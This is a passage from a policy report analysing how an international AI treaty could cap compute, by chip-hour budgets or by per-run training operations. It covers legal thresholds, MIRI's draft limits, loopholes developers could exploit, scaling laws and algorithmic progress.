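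Shavit designed the scheme for rules on individual training runs, but inspectors could also use it to check a chip-hour budget. Copies saved at random moments are a random sample of the chip-hours used. If an owner declares 10 percent of those hours as training, 100 of 1,000 copies should come from training runs, give or take 20. If 150 do, the declaration is almost certainly false. This works only if inspectors can tell which copies came from training runs.

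### When training passes as inference

A budget for all chip-hours avoids the need to classify work as training or inference, but it restricts chatbots and search engines as well as the training of new models. Limiting only training would spare those services but give developers a reason to report training as inference. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer who claims to use 80 percent of a data center for inference while the whole site trains one model. With 100,000 H100s running all year, the mislabeled 80 percent would come to 700 million H100-hours, enough for 10^27 operations.

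Sensors have a reasonable chance of exposing hidden work if it is pre-training, which has a recognizable rhythm. Reinforcement learning is much harder to classify because the model generates its attempts at a task by ordinary inference. Suppose generating the attempts takes 20 million H100-hours and adjusting the parameters takes 10 million. If only the adjustments count as training, only a third of the project's chip-hours count toward the cap.

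Developers can also run the two stages in different data centers, as Zhong and colleagues did. The site that generates attempts does the same kind of work as a chatbot service. Kimpson's current probe would probably not flag that site, because it is designed to detect work that differs from ordinary inference.

Slow connections would not solve the problem either. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow limits on the connections between chips, or on their speed, to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. Scher and Thiergart describe, for example, 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside, fast enough for text but too slow for the corrections exchanged in ordinary training. But attempts at a task are usually text, so the slow link could carry them. The site would need updated copies of the model from time to time, but even at 1 gigabit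 per second, a model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each would arrive in 19 minutes.

A treaty could instead classify hours by what happens to the output. Hours spent generating text would count as training if the developer later used the text to change a model. To check this, inspectors would have to trace data from one job to the next. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sketches a device that would tally all the computation that could have contributed to a result. For data of unknown origin, the device might have to impose a delay of months to stop owners from joining separate jobs into a larger one. Some labels would also change after the fact. Hours spent answering customers this year would count as inference until the developer trained on those conversations next year.

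Shavit's scheme is also harder to apply to reinforcement learning. Shavit suggests that owners commit to their data and settings before training starts, to stop them from faking a model's training history. But in reinforcement learning, the model produces much of the data during training, so owners can't commit to that data in advance.

A separate cap on training hours is therefore credible for pre-training but weak for reinforcement learning. A safer rule would count every chip-hour a developer uses toward its cap, except those it can trace to outside customers, whose own records an auditor could check. Hours spent generating attempts at reinforcement learning tasks, writing training text and running experiments would then all count, whatever the developer called them.

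### Idle chips and saved hours

The treaty has to define when a chip is "in use". Cloud companies usually charge for the time a customer reserves a chip, even if the chip sits idle. Counting only the time spent computing would be fairer to owners but harder to check. Kimpson and colleagues measured between 63 and 96 watts on an idle A100, depending partly on what it had just finished, so light work could pass for idling. The simplest rule for inspectors would be to count every hour a chip is powered on, which would encourage owners to switch off chips they don't need.

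The main weakness of a chip-hour budget is that owners can switch idle chips back on. To stay within an annual budget of 70 million hours, an owner of 100,000 H100s would leave them idle 92 percent of the time, but could repeat a 10^26-operation run in any 29 days. Google's larger fleet, about 5 million H100-equivalents, could use 70 million H100-hours in 14 hours. Inspectors who read the meters once a month would learn of a violation long after it had ended, so a low budget for a large fleet needs continuous metering or a way to lock idle chips.

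With calendar-year budgets, a company could use one year's 70 million chip-hours in December and the next year's in January, and complete a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in about two months. Limiting the chip-hours used in any 12 consecutive months would prevent that.

Saving unused hours creates a similar problem. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes yearly allowances for the operations used in inference, which companies could save for later or sell, as they can with pollution permits. Saving makes sense for inference because demand varies and no single year's total is especially dangerous. With training hours, a company that saved its full allowance for three years could use four years' worth on one model in the fourth. Sales between companies could also concentrate a whole country's hours in one company. A treaty meant to slow the largest projects should let unused training hours expire, or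 at least limit how many one company can save or buy.

Even then, a developer can start training a model on one year's budget and continue on the next year's. Three years at 70 million H100-hours a year would allow about 3 × 10^26 operations for one model. Like a cap on the stock of chips, the budget slows such a project but does not limit the total operations it can use.

### Why proposals use other units

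No law or published proposal appears to use chip-hours as its main unit. Shavit mentions them only as one possible basis for a rule. *AI Cap-and-Trade* counts operations, and the export-audit proposal uses chip-hours only to decide whom to audit. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes "Plan A", a proposal by Larsen and colleagues to limit the production of computing hardware by auctioning tradable permits to build it.

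One likely reason is the amount of monitoring required. Inspectors can check a cap on ownership without records of how the chips are used, as Baker and colleagues point out, but they need those records to check a chip-hour budget. Governments that accept such close monitoring may prefer to limit training operations, which relate more closely to what a model can do. Few proposals are designed for continuous metering. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven rely on inspectors at the site to check what chips are doing, but only four include monitoring devices in or beside the chips.

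Chip-hours may be more useful to inspectors than to the people who write the limit. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center could prove compliance by showing that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. If inspectors have accounted for all but 5 million of a site's H100-hours, the remaining hours would yield only about 7 × 10^24 operations at 40 percent utilization. That would rule out a secret run of 10^25 operations unless the owner used the chips much more efficiently or did part of the run at another site.

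## Capping the operations used in a training run

A cap on training operations limits how much arithmetic may go into one model, whichever chips are used and however long they take. AI laws in Europe and the United States already use this unit, but only to decide which developers have extra duties. A developer can forecast the total with a simple calculation before training starts. Agreeing on which computation counts toward a model is harder, and showing that nobody has secretly trained another model is harder still.

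### Two ways to estimate the total

For an ordinary language model, two numbers are enough:

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes two of them, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the corrections to the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the training run took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25, operations.

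The formula leaves out some work, mainly the arithmetic that relates each word to the earlier ones in a long text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 operations for the same model, about 7 percent more. Models called mixtures of experts use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. A model that has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token therefore needs a tenth of the operations that its full size suggests.

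The other method starts from the hardware, as in the calculation for the reference cluster. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a small language model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. At an assumed utilization of 50 percent, that comes to 370,000 × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10^23 operations.

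The hardware method needs no details of the model's design, which developers like to keep secret. But it depends heavily on utilization, which is typically between 20 and 60 percent for language models. It also counts all the work the chips did, including work that a rule excludes. In a comparison of both methods on 23 models, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier research that Erben and colleagues cite put the largest difference at about a factor of two.

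A difference of that size can decide whether a limit applies. Suppose one method gives 9 × 10^24 operations and the other 1.26 × 10^25, on either side of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and take their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is 1.06 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The European Commission instead accepts any method that the developer honestly believes to be accurate within 30 percent. A developer could then report 9.9 × 10^24 when the true total was almost 1.3 × 10^25. A treaty with a hard ceiling could avoid this by applying the ceiling to the top of the error range.

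Both documents count every operation equally, whatever the number format. A training run on H100s therefore reaches the cap about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit arithmetic.

### What counts toward a run

Developers rarely produce a model in a single run. They try out designs, abandon some runs, train the chosen model on text, use other models to generate training material for it (synthetic data), and then improve it with reinforcement learning. The EU's AI Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for training. According to its preamble, this includes activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as generating synthetic data.

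The European Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under them, developers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test, which counts a computation if it directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

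| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs and experiments | Excluded | Excluded |
| Synthetic data | Included, with discarded samples, unless the data is public | Excluded if other models could reuse it |
| Fine-tuning by the same developer | Included | Included |
| Reinforcement learning | Included, except for training a separate model that scores the attempts | Included, with the attempts, because they depend on the current model |
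| Distillation (training a "student" on a "teacher" model's outputs) | Teacher's training excluded, private outputs included as synthetic data | Teacher's training excluded, its work for this student included |
| Merged models | Training of all the models included | Shared base included once, plus each model's separate training |
| New run from old weights | Old training included | Old training included, but only the largest model's if several are combined |

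The biggest disagreement is about synthetic data. In the European Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the computation for generating all 100. Generation can account for most of the total. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If a model the same size as the one being trained generates ten tokens for every one the developer keeps, generation adds 20 operations per parameter for each token kept, raising the total from 6 to 26.

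Erben and colleagues object to counting the computation used to generate synthetic data, because a developer can store the data, sell it or use it for several models. A company that bought the data would report far less computation than one that generated it, though both would end up with the same model. It is also difficult to tell how much of a dataset was written by a model, or by which model. These are good reasons to leave this computation out of a reporting rule. For a treaty that prohibits large runs, however, the Commission's broader rule is safer, because a developer could otherwise shift much of the computation into generating data, where it would not count toward the limit.

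The same issue is more serious in reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained in 2017 by having it play against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99 percent of the operations. Language models are less extreme, but the share of their training computation that comes after pre-training is growing. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 took about 1 percent as many operations as pre-training. For the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, they cite an estimate that the share was about 20 percent.

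Neither document counts failed runs, because they contribute to the final model only through the lessons people draw from them. A company's chips may therefore perform far more operations than its declared runs add up to, and an inspector has to account for the difference.

When one company modifies another's model, the European Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. For Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, more than the EU's threshold for a whole model. The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet this condition.

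### Thresholds in law

The AI Act's main threshold is 10^25 operations. The law presumes that a model trained with more than this has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models and therefore poses a "systemic risk". The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission will not accept safety measures as a reason for an exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

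The guidelines, not the law itself, set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations. The European Commission uses it, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, to decide whether a model is "general-purpose". Developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, with some exemptions for openly released models.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

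There is disagreement over whether 10^25 is still the right threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26, because the lower threshold would cover many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted the threshold to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which regulators could examine thoroughly. Their projections of how many models would pass 10^25 by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so the regulator's workload was hard to predict.

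LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April, experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the threshold among the amendments.

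California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, the number in President Biden's revoked executive order. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, counts operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original run. Developers must publish a report when they release a model above the threshold and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also requires safety plans and incident reports.

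In Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. It would forbid developers to deploy a model trained with more than that unless they took part in a federal testing program. Like the laws already in force, it would not limit the size of a training run.

### MIRI's proposed prohibitions

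MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require advance approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and that limit. Developers could keep using models that existed before the agreement, including much larger ones, but could not add more than 10^23 operations of post-training. The treaty would also allow exceptions, for example for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests.

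| Operations | H100s needed for a 90-day run | Laws in force or signed | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3 | None | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 | 32 | EU documentation duties | Limit for post-training |
| 10^24 | 320 | None | Limit for training |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | EU systemic-risk duties | Prohibited |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | California and New York | Prohibited |

The chip numbers are based on 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization. The reference cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach MIRI's training limit in less than three days.

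MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice. Like Sastry and colleagues, MIRI would limit an input because developers learn a model's capabilities only after training. But it admits that nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other dangerous system.

Scaling laws can't be used to work out how many operations a superintelligence would need, because they forecast how well a model predicts text, not which particular skills it will have. They also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both have changed. MIRI therefore calls its limit a gamble that 10^24 operations would not be enough for a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins. Separate restrictions on research are supposed to keep those methods from improving,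 and inspectors would check that monitored runs use only algorithms from before the treaty.

Given this uncertainty, MIRI prefers a limit well below the current frontier. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many. Both models were openly released in 2025. MIRI also expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, by which time developers could do more with the same number of operations. The monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations is meant to be high enough that hobbyists don't cross it by accident.

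MIRI acknowledges that a threshold set too low would forgo a great deal of benefit. It also acknowledges that a run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000 chips, but it gave ease of detection little weight. A run at the limit costs only about a million dollars, so monitoring under the treaty would have to cover universities and small companies as well as the leading developers.

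MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 operations is stricter for larger models, because the same number of operations covers less training. For Llama 3.1, it covers about 41 billion tokens. Erben and colleagues estimate that the model's fine-tuning took 1 percent of its training total, or about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, which would have exceeded the limit. Under the EU's one-third rule, another company could use more than 100 times as many operations as MIRI would allow before taking on a provider's duties.

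### Declared and undeclared runs

A developer can forecast the size of a run because it has to reserve chips and choose a design beforehand. According to Erben and colleagues, the forecast is very uncertain 3 to 12 months before training, when the developer is planning its infrastructure. It becomes reliable in the last two weeks, once the developer has finished its trial runs and committed the chips. The European Commission asks developers to make their estimate before pre-training and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold. A regulator can therefore learn of a large run before it begins, but perhaps only by a few days.

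Inspectors can't observe the size of a training run from outside the building. Sensors inside may identify training, but they can't show whether this month's run continues last month's, so an inspector needs the developer's records to add up the total operations for one model.

Erben and colleagues distinguish checking a developer's declared amount from making sure that there are no undeclared runs. For a declared run, the regulator can compare the model-based and hardware-based estimates with each other and with the electricity used. It can also ask the cloud company how many chips the developer rented and for how long. If a model performs unusually well for its declared size, that is another reason to investigate, although better data or algorithms could be the cause.

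These comparisons detect careless reporting more easily than deliberate fraud. Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a violation, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A developer could also falsify both estimates consistently. If it reported half the true number of tokens, and 20 percent utilization instead of 40, both methods would give half the true total. The cloud company's records would still match because the reported chip-hours would be correct, and 20 percent utilization is low but within the usual range. To detect the fraud, inspectors would have to examine the training data or repeat parts of the run, as in Shavit's scheme.

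Proving that every run has been declared is a much larger task, because the inspector has to account for chips whose owners have reported nothing. Erben and colleagues' proposals include a register of large clusters, protection for whistleblowers and a duty for cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. The EU could not do this alone, since about 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe.

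The lower the limit, the more complete this accounting has to be. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 H100s, or 0.08 percent of the world's roughly 42 million H100-equivalents. A run of 10^24 operations of the same length needs only 320, or less than 0.001 percent. More than 9 million H100-equivalents may have no publicly known owner, which is enough for about 280 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations. Until governments trace them, inspectors could not rule out an undeclared run at any of these thresholds.

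The hardest part of enforcing a cap on operations therefore depends on a chip registry. A complete registry would let inspectors check only known sites. Without one, the cap constrains only developers who report honestly or fear that an employee will expose them.

### Dividing a run and building on older models

The simplest way around a per-run limit is to stop just below it, save the weights and continue training from them in a new run. Three runs of 4 × 10^24 operations on the same weights would each comply with a limit of 10^25, but the resulting model would have been trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Counting operations cumulatively across runs prevents this. MIRI's post-training limit needs the same rule, since a developer could otherwise use 10^24 operations in ten successive rounds of 10^23.

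Dividing the work between companies is harder to prevent. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and another trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, is above the EU threshold, but the first company never reached the threshold on its own. The second used only 31 percent of the original amount, so under the one-third rule it would normally not count as the provider of a new model. The Commission could still designate the model if it knew about it. A treaty could cover such cases by requiring every developer to include in its total all the operations previously used to train the weights it starts from.

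Combining separately trained models creates a similar problem. A developer could train ten models with 10^25 operations each and use them as the starting parts of one mixture of experts. The operations add up to 10^26, but Erben and colleagues would count only the largest part, or 10^25. They chose this rule because a combination of ten models is usually not ten times as capable as one, but they concede that developers could use the rule to hide operations. The European Commission's rule of counting all the weights is stricter and would suit a treaty better.

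Distillation is the most serious gap in a limit like MIRI's. The draft lets people keep using models from before the agreement, and those models could generate training data for new ones. Generating a trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 takes about 8 × 10^23 operations. If these count toward the new model's total, they use up most of its allowance of 10^24. If they don't, the new model benefits from a much larger model's training with little added to its total. The European Commission counts the operations used to generate such data only while the data is private, so a developer could remove them from the total by publishing it. A treaty would have to count these operations whether or not the data is public, or limit the training data that older models may generate.

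Developers could also change the arithmetic. BitNet, a type of neural network, replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest this could lower the count from 6 operations per parameter and token to as little as 0.16. But they derive that figure from the energy saved, and an addition is still an operation. A treaty that accepted the lower figure would let a developer train on almost 38 times as many tokens. California's law avoids part of the problem by counting "integer or floating-point operations", so switching to whole numbers doesn't lower the count.

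Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model inside the company might not avoid the EU's rules either. The European Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product for others. MIRI's limit applies to the training itself, so it would cover a model even if nobody outside the company ever used it.

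All these counting rules depend on knowing where a model's weights came from, but a file of weights contains no reliable record of how it was trained. A developer who secretly trained a large model could claim that it dated from before the agreement. The parties could make this harder by recording a digital fingerprint of every existing large model, including unreleased ones, on the agreement's first day and treating any unlisted model as new.

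## How well each unit tracks dangerous capability

A cap on training operations works only if the number of operations predicts the finished model's abilities well. Across hundreds of models, those trained with more operations have tended to score higher on tests. But the correlation is weaker for any single skill, and it changes from year to year as developers learn to get the same performance from fewer operations.

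### More training, higher scores

A common form of scaling law is:

**error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other values from small test runs. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow. The formula forecasts only a model's error in predicting text, which, as MIRI points out, means little until someone connects it to a real ability.

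In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, with training operations for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times as many operations raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50 to 69 percent. Computation explained 77 percent of the performance of the best model in the earliest part of the period and 88 percent in the latest. The later of these two models used almost 5,000 times as many training operations as the earlier one.

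Among all 809 models, however, computation explained only 32 percent of the differences in performance. Even after Mertens and colleagues accounted for developer and release date, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as many operations as those at the 90th percentile to achieve the same performance. The number of operations is therefore useful for identifying the leading models but poor for ranking the rest. MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 operations is well below the frontier, in the range where computation and performance are less closely related.

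*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, where training methods and data were the same, capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training operations. A tenfold increase in operations added about 0.39 points on average, though this estimate comes from only twelve models.

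### Predicting a single skill

Average scores hide large differences between skills. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with hard mathematics problems, the efficiency gap grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had focused on mathematics.

Coding is another example. GPT-4.5 was a very large model, but Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Among 2026 models, GPT-6 Astra scores higher overall than Claude Fable 5.1 (166 to 164) but lower in software engineering (164 to 167), according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

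General tests only indirectly measure the skills that matter for a treaty, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a network. Developers can also train a model to do well on popular tests without making it equally good at other work. The evidence linking training operations to dangerous skills is therefore weaker than the evidence linking those operations to test scores.

### The same performance from fewer operations

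Researchers usually call the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given performance "algorithmic progress", although better training data contributes too. The standard historical estimate is from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pre-training computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 3 each year.

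Most later estimates are higher. Ho and colleagues' 2025 study put the fall at about 6 times per year, though results from separate Llama generations ranged from 1 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined the most efficient models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16 to 60 times, depending on how it averaged the trends. Taking other evidence into account, it estimated about 20 times for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10 times, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6 times when the amount of data and the model's size stay the same.

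These rates determine how quickly a fixed cap loosens:

**equivalent size at the start = cap × (yearly fall)^years**

If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, then after two years a cap of 10^25 operations allows a model that would have taken 9 × 10^25 operations to train at the start. At Epoch AI's rate, the cap allows a model that would have taken 10^27 operations.

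| Estimate | Yearly fall | What a 10^25 cap admits after two years | Time until it admits the equivalent of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 2.6 × 10^25 | 4.9 years |
| 2024 historical estimate | 3 times | 9 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 3.6 × 10^26 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 10^27 | 1 year |
| MIRI | 20 times | 4 × 10^27 | 9 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catching up to a level that an earlier model has already reached, which is the relevant rate for a cap below the current frontier. Advancing the frontier with the same computation may be slower, because there is no existing model to copy.

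Data are also scarce. Developers rarely publish their training operations, and a trend for one level of capability may depend on a handful of models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training computation. If that monthly fall continued for a year, the computation needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. The 2024 estimate has a different weakness: it assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the estimated progress up to nine times slower.

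### Whether small models benefit as much

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues challenge the idea that efficiency improves at the same rate for models of all sizes in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. To find where it came from, they removed individual improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. They estimated that others in the literature contributed a further gain of less than 10-fold, for a total below 100-fold at small scale.

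Most of the remaining gain seems to depend on the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI's summary of the results, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than the older LSTM design in runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds for other improvements, the capability allowed under a low cap will grow more slowly than under a high one, because developers held to small runs will miss much of the benefit of new methods.

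Gundlach and colleagues' results call for caution because their experiments used at most about 10^18 operations and the results were extrapolated to 10^23. The experiments also did not test gains from better data or post-training, which may be large for small models. Mertens and colleagues included those gains by comparing finished models. They found that the major developers' smallest model to reach a fixed MMLU-Pro score went from about 1.3 × 10^23 training operations to 2.5 × 10^21 in roughly two years, a 50-fold fall. The operations needed for the same performance thus fell from more than ten times MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10^22 to well below it.

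The two results are compatible if small models improved mainly through better data and help from larger models. In that case, a treaty that restricted only research on new algorithms would leave much of the progress unrestricted.

Improving methods also takes computation. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving users. A tight cap on chips or power would restrict those experiments, but a cap on each training run would not affect most of them.

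A freeze on the size of training runs would slow progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 points per year on their capability scale, and estimated that about 0.3 points of that yearly gain would continue even if training operations stopped growing. Their scale also roughly predicts the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person takes. By their conversion, that length would triple each year under a freeze instead of growing 7.6-fold. The 0.3 estimate is uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5.

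Continued progress eventually undermines limits on chips too. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers could train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters, and that limiting computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train one.

### Learning from stronger models

Distillation gives the developer of a small model some of the benefit of a larger model's training without repeating it. DistilBERT, an early example, is a small copy of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and took about 3 percent as much computation to train, according to Epoch AI.

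Distillation may help explain how developers with few chips stay close to the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months on Epoch AI's capability index. The gap also reflects those developers' own research and large training runs, so it doesn't measure the effect of distillation alone.

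Distillation is much better for catching up than for getting ahead, because the small model learns from a stronger one. A cap on the largest training runs would therefore also limit what later small models could learn, though they could still learn from strong models that already exist when the treaty begins.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Until 2025, OpenAI increased pre-training computation roughly a hundredfold with each main GPT model. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer. OpenAI instead used a smaller model and did much more post-training, including reinforcement learning. GPT-5 probably took less training computation than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

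GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. At the average rate they found for the Llama models, a gain of that size would have required about 28 times as many operations. A regulator who ranked the two models by training computation would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

Much of the improvement came from reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on science and mathematics tests. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points per year since these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for non-reasoning models.

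Operations used in reinforcement learning can count toward a training cap, but each one may improve a model much more or much less than an operation used in pre-training. Developers publish too little about post-training for outsiders to measure the difference.

Longer reasoning also improves answers without changing the model. Earlier research cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that 10 to 100 times more training computation can cut inference computation by about a factor of 10. If so, a developer limited to a tenth of the training operations might compensate by using 3 to 10 times as much computation on each answer. That would be expensive for a chatbot with millions of users but affordable for a few valuable tasks. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing rules based on training computation and found none that attaches a duty to inference.

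### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem shows how much a developer can get from inference. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on it and other open problems. The group that solved it had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The agents could run code and exchange messages. Staff gave groups different versions of the problem and later passed useful ideas between the groups.

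The Navier–Stokes work produced about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI executives put its cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens from all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million.

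OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, but if the model used a trillion parameters for each token, writing 130 billion tokens would take about 2.6 × 10^23 operations. That is about a quarter of what MIRI's treaty would allow for one training run and less than 0.3 percent of the 10^26 threshold in California's law. The estimate leaves out the operations needed to process the text the agents read, which could add a lot.

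A cap on each training run would not have restricted this work, because the agents were using a model, not training one. The cap could still have prevented the result by stopping OpenAI from training the model. OpenAI used an internal system that it describes as much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It had been training this system since August 28 and gave the agents a further-trained version during the project. Once such a model exists, however, a training cap does not limit how many copies its owner runs.

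A cap on chips or power would cover the hardware for as long as the agents ran, but it would have to be very tight to stop a project of this size. In the example, the reference cluster of 10,000 H100s could generate the 130 billion tokens in 88 hours at about 8 percent of its peak speed. Google has the equivalent of about 500 times as many H100s. A looser cap would limit how many such projects a company could run at once and make each one compete with ordinary services for chips.

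### A first filter or a fixed ceiling

In 2024, Heim and Koessler defended training-compute thresholds as a first filter. As *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) summarizes their argument, a threshold identifies general-purpose models that may be risky, and regulators then examine those models more closely. Training compute suits this purpose because it is related to capability and easier to measure than other inputs.

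Sara Hooker, also writing in 2024, called compute thresholds shortsighted. MIRI cites her work for several problems with these thresholds: the relationship between operations and risk is uncertain, a smaller training run with better algorithms and data can outperform a larger one, and the effects of post-training and inference are poorly understood.

Heim has since accepted part of this criticism. In a 2025 study, Erben, Heim and colleagues state that longer reasoning, synthetic data and self-play have weakened the correlation between pre-training computation and capability. They still consider training computation the best proxy available before a model is deployed, but they recommend using thresholds to find the most advanced models of the day, not to mark a fixed level of capability.

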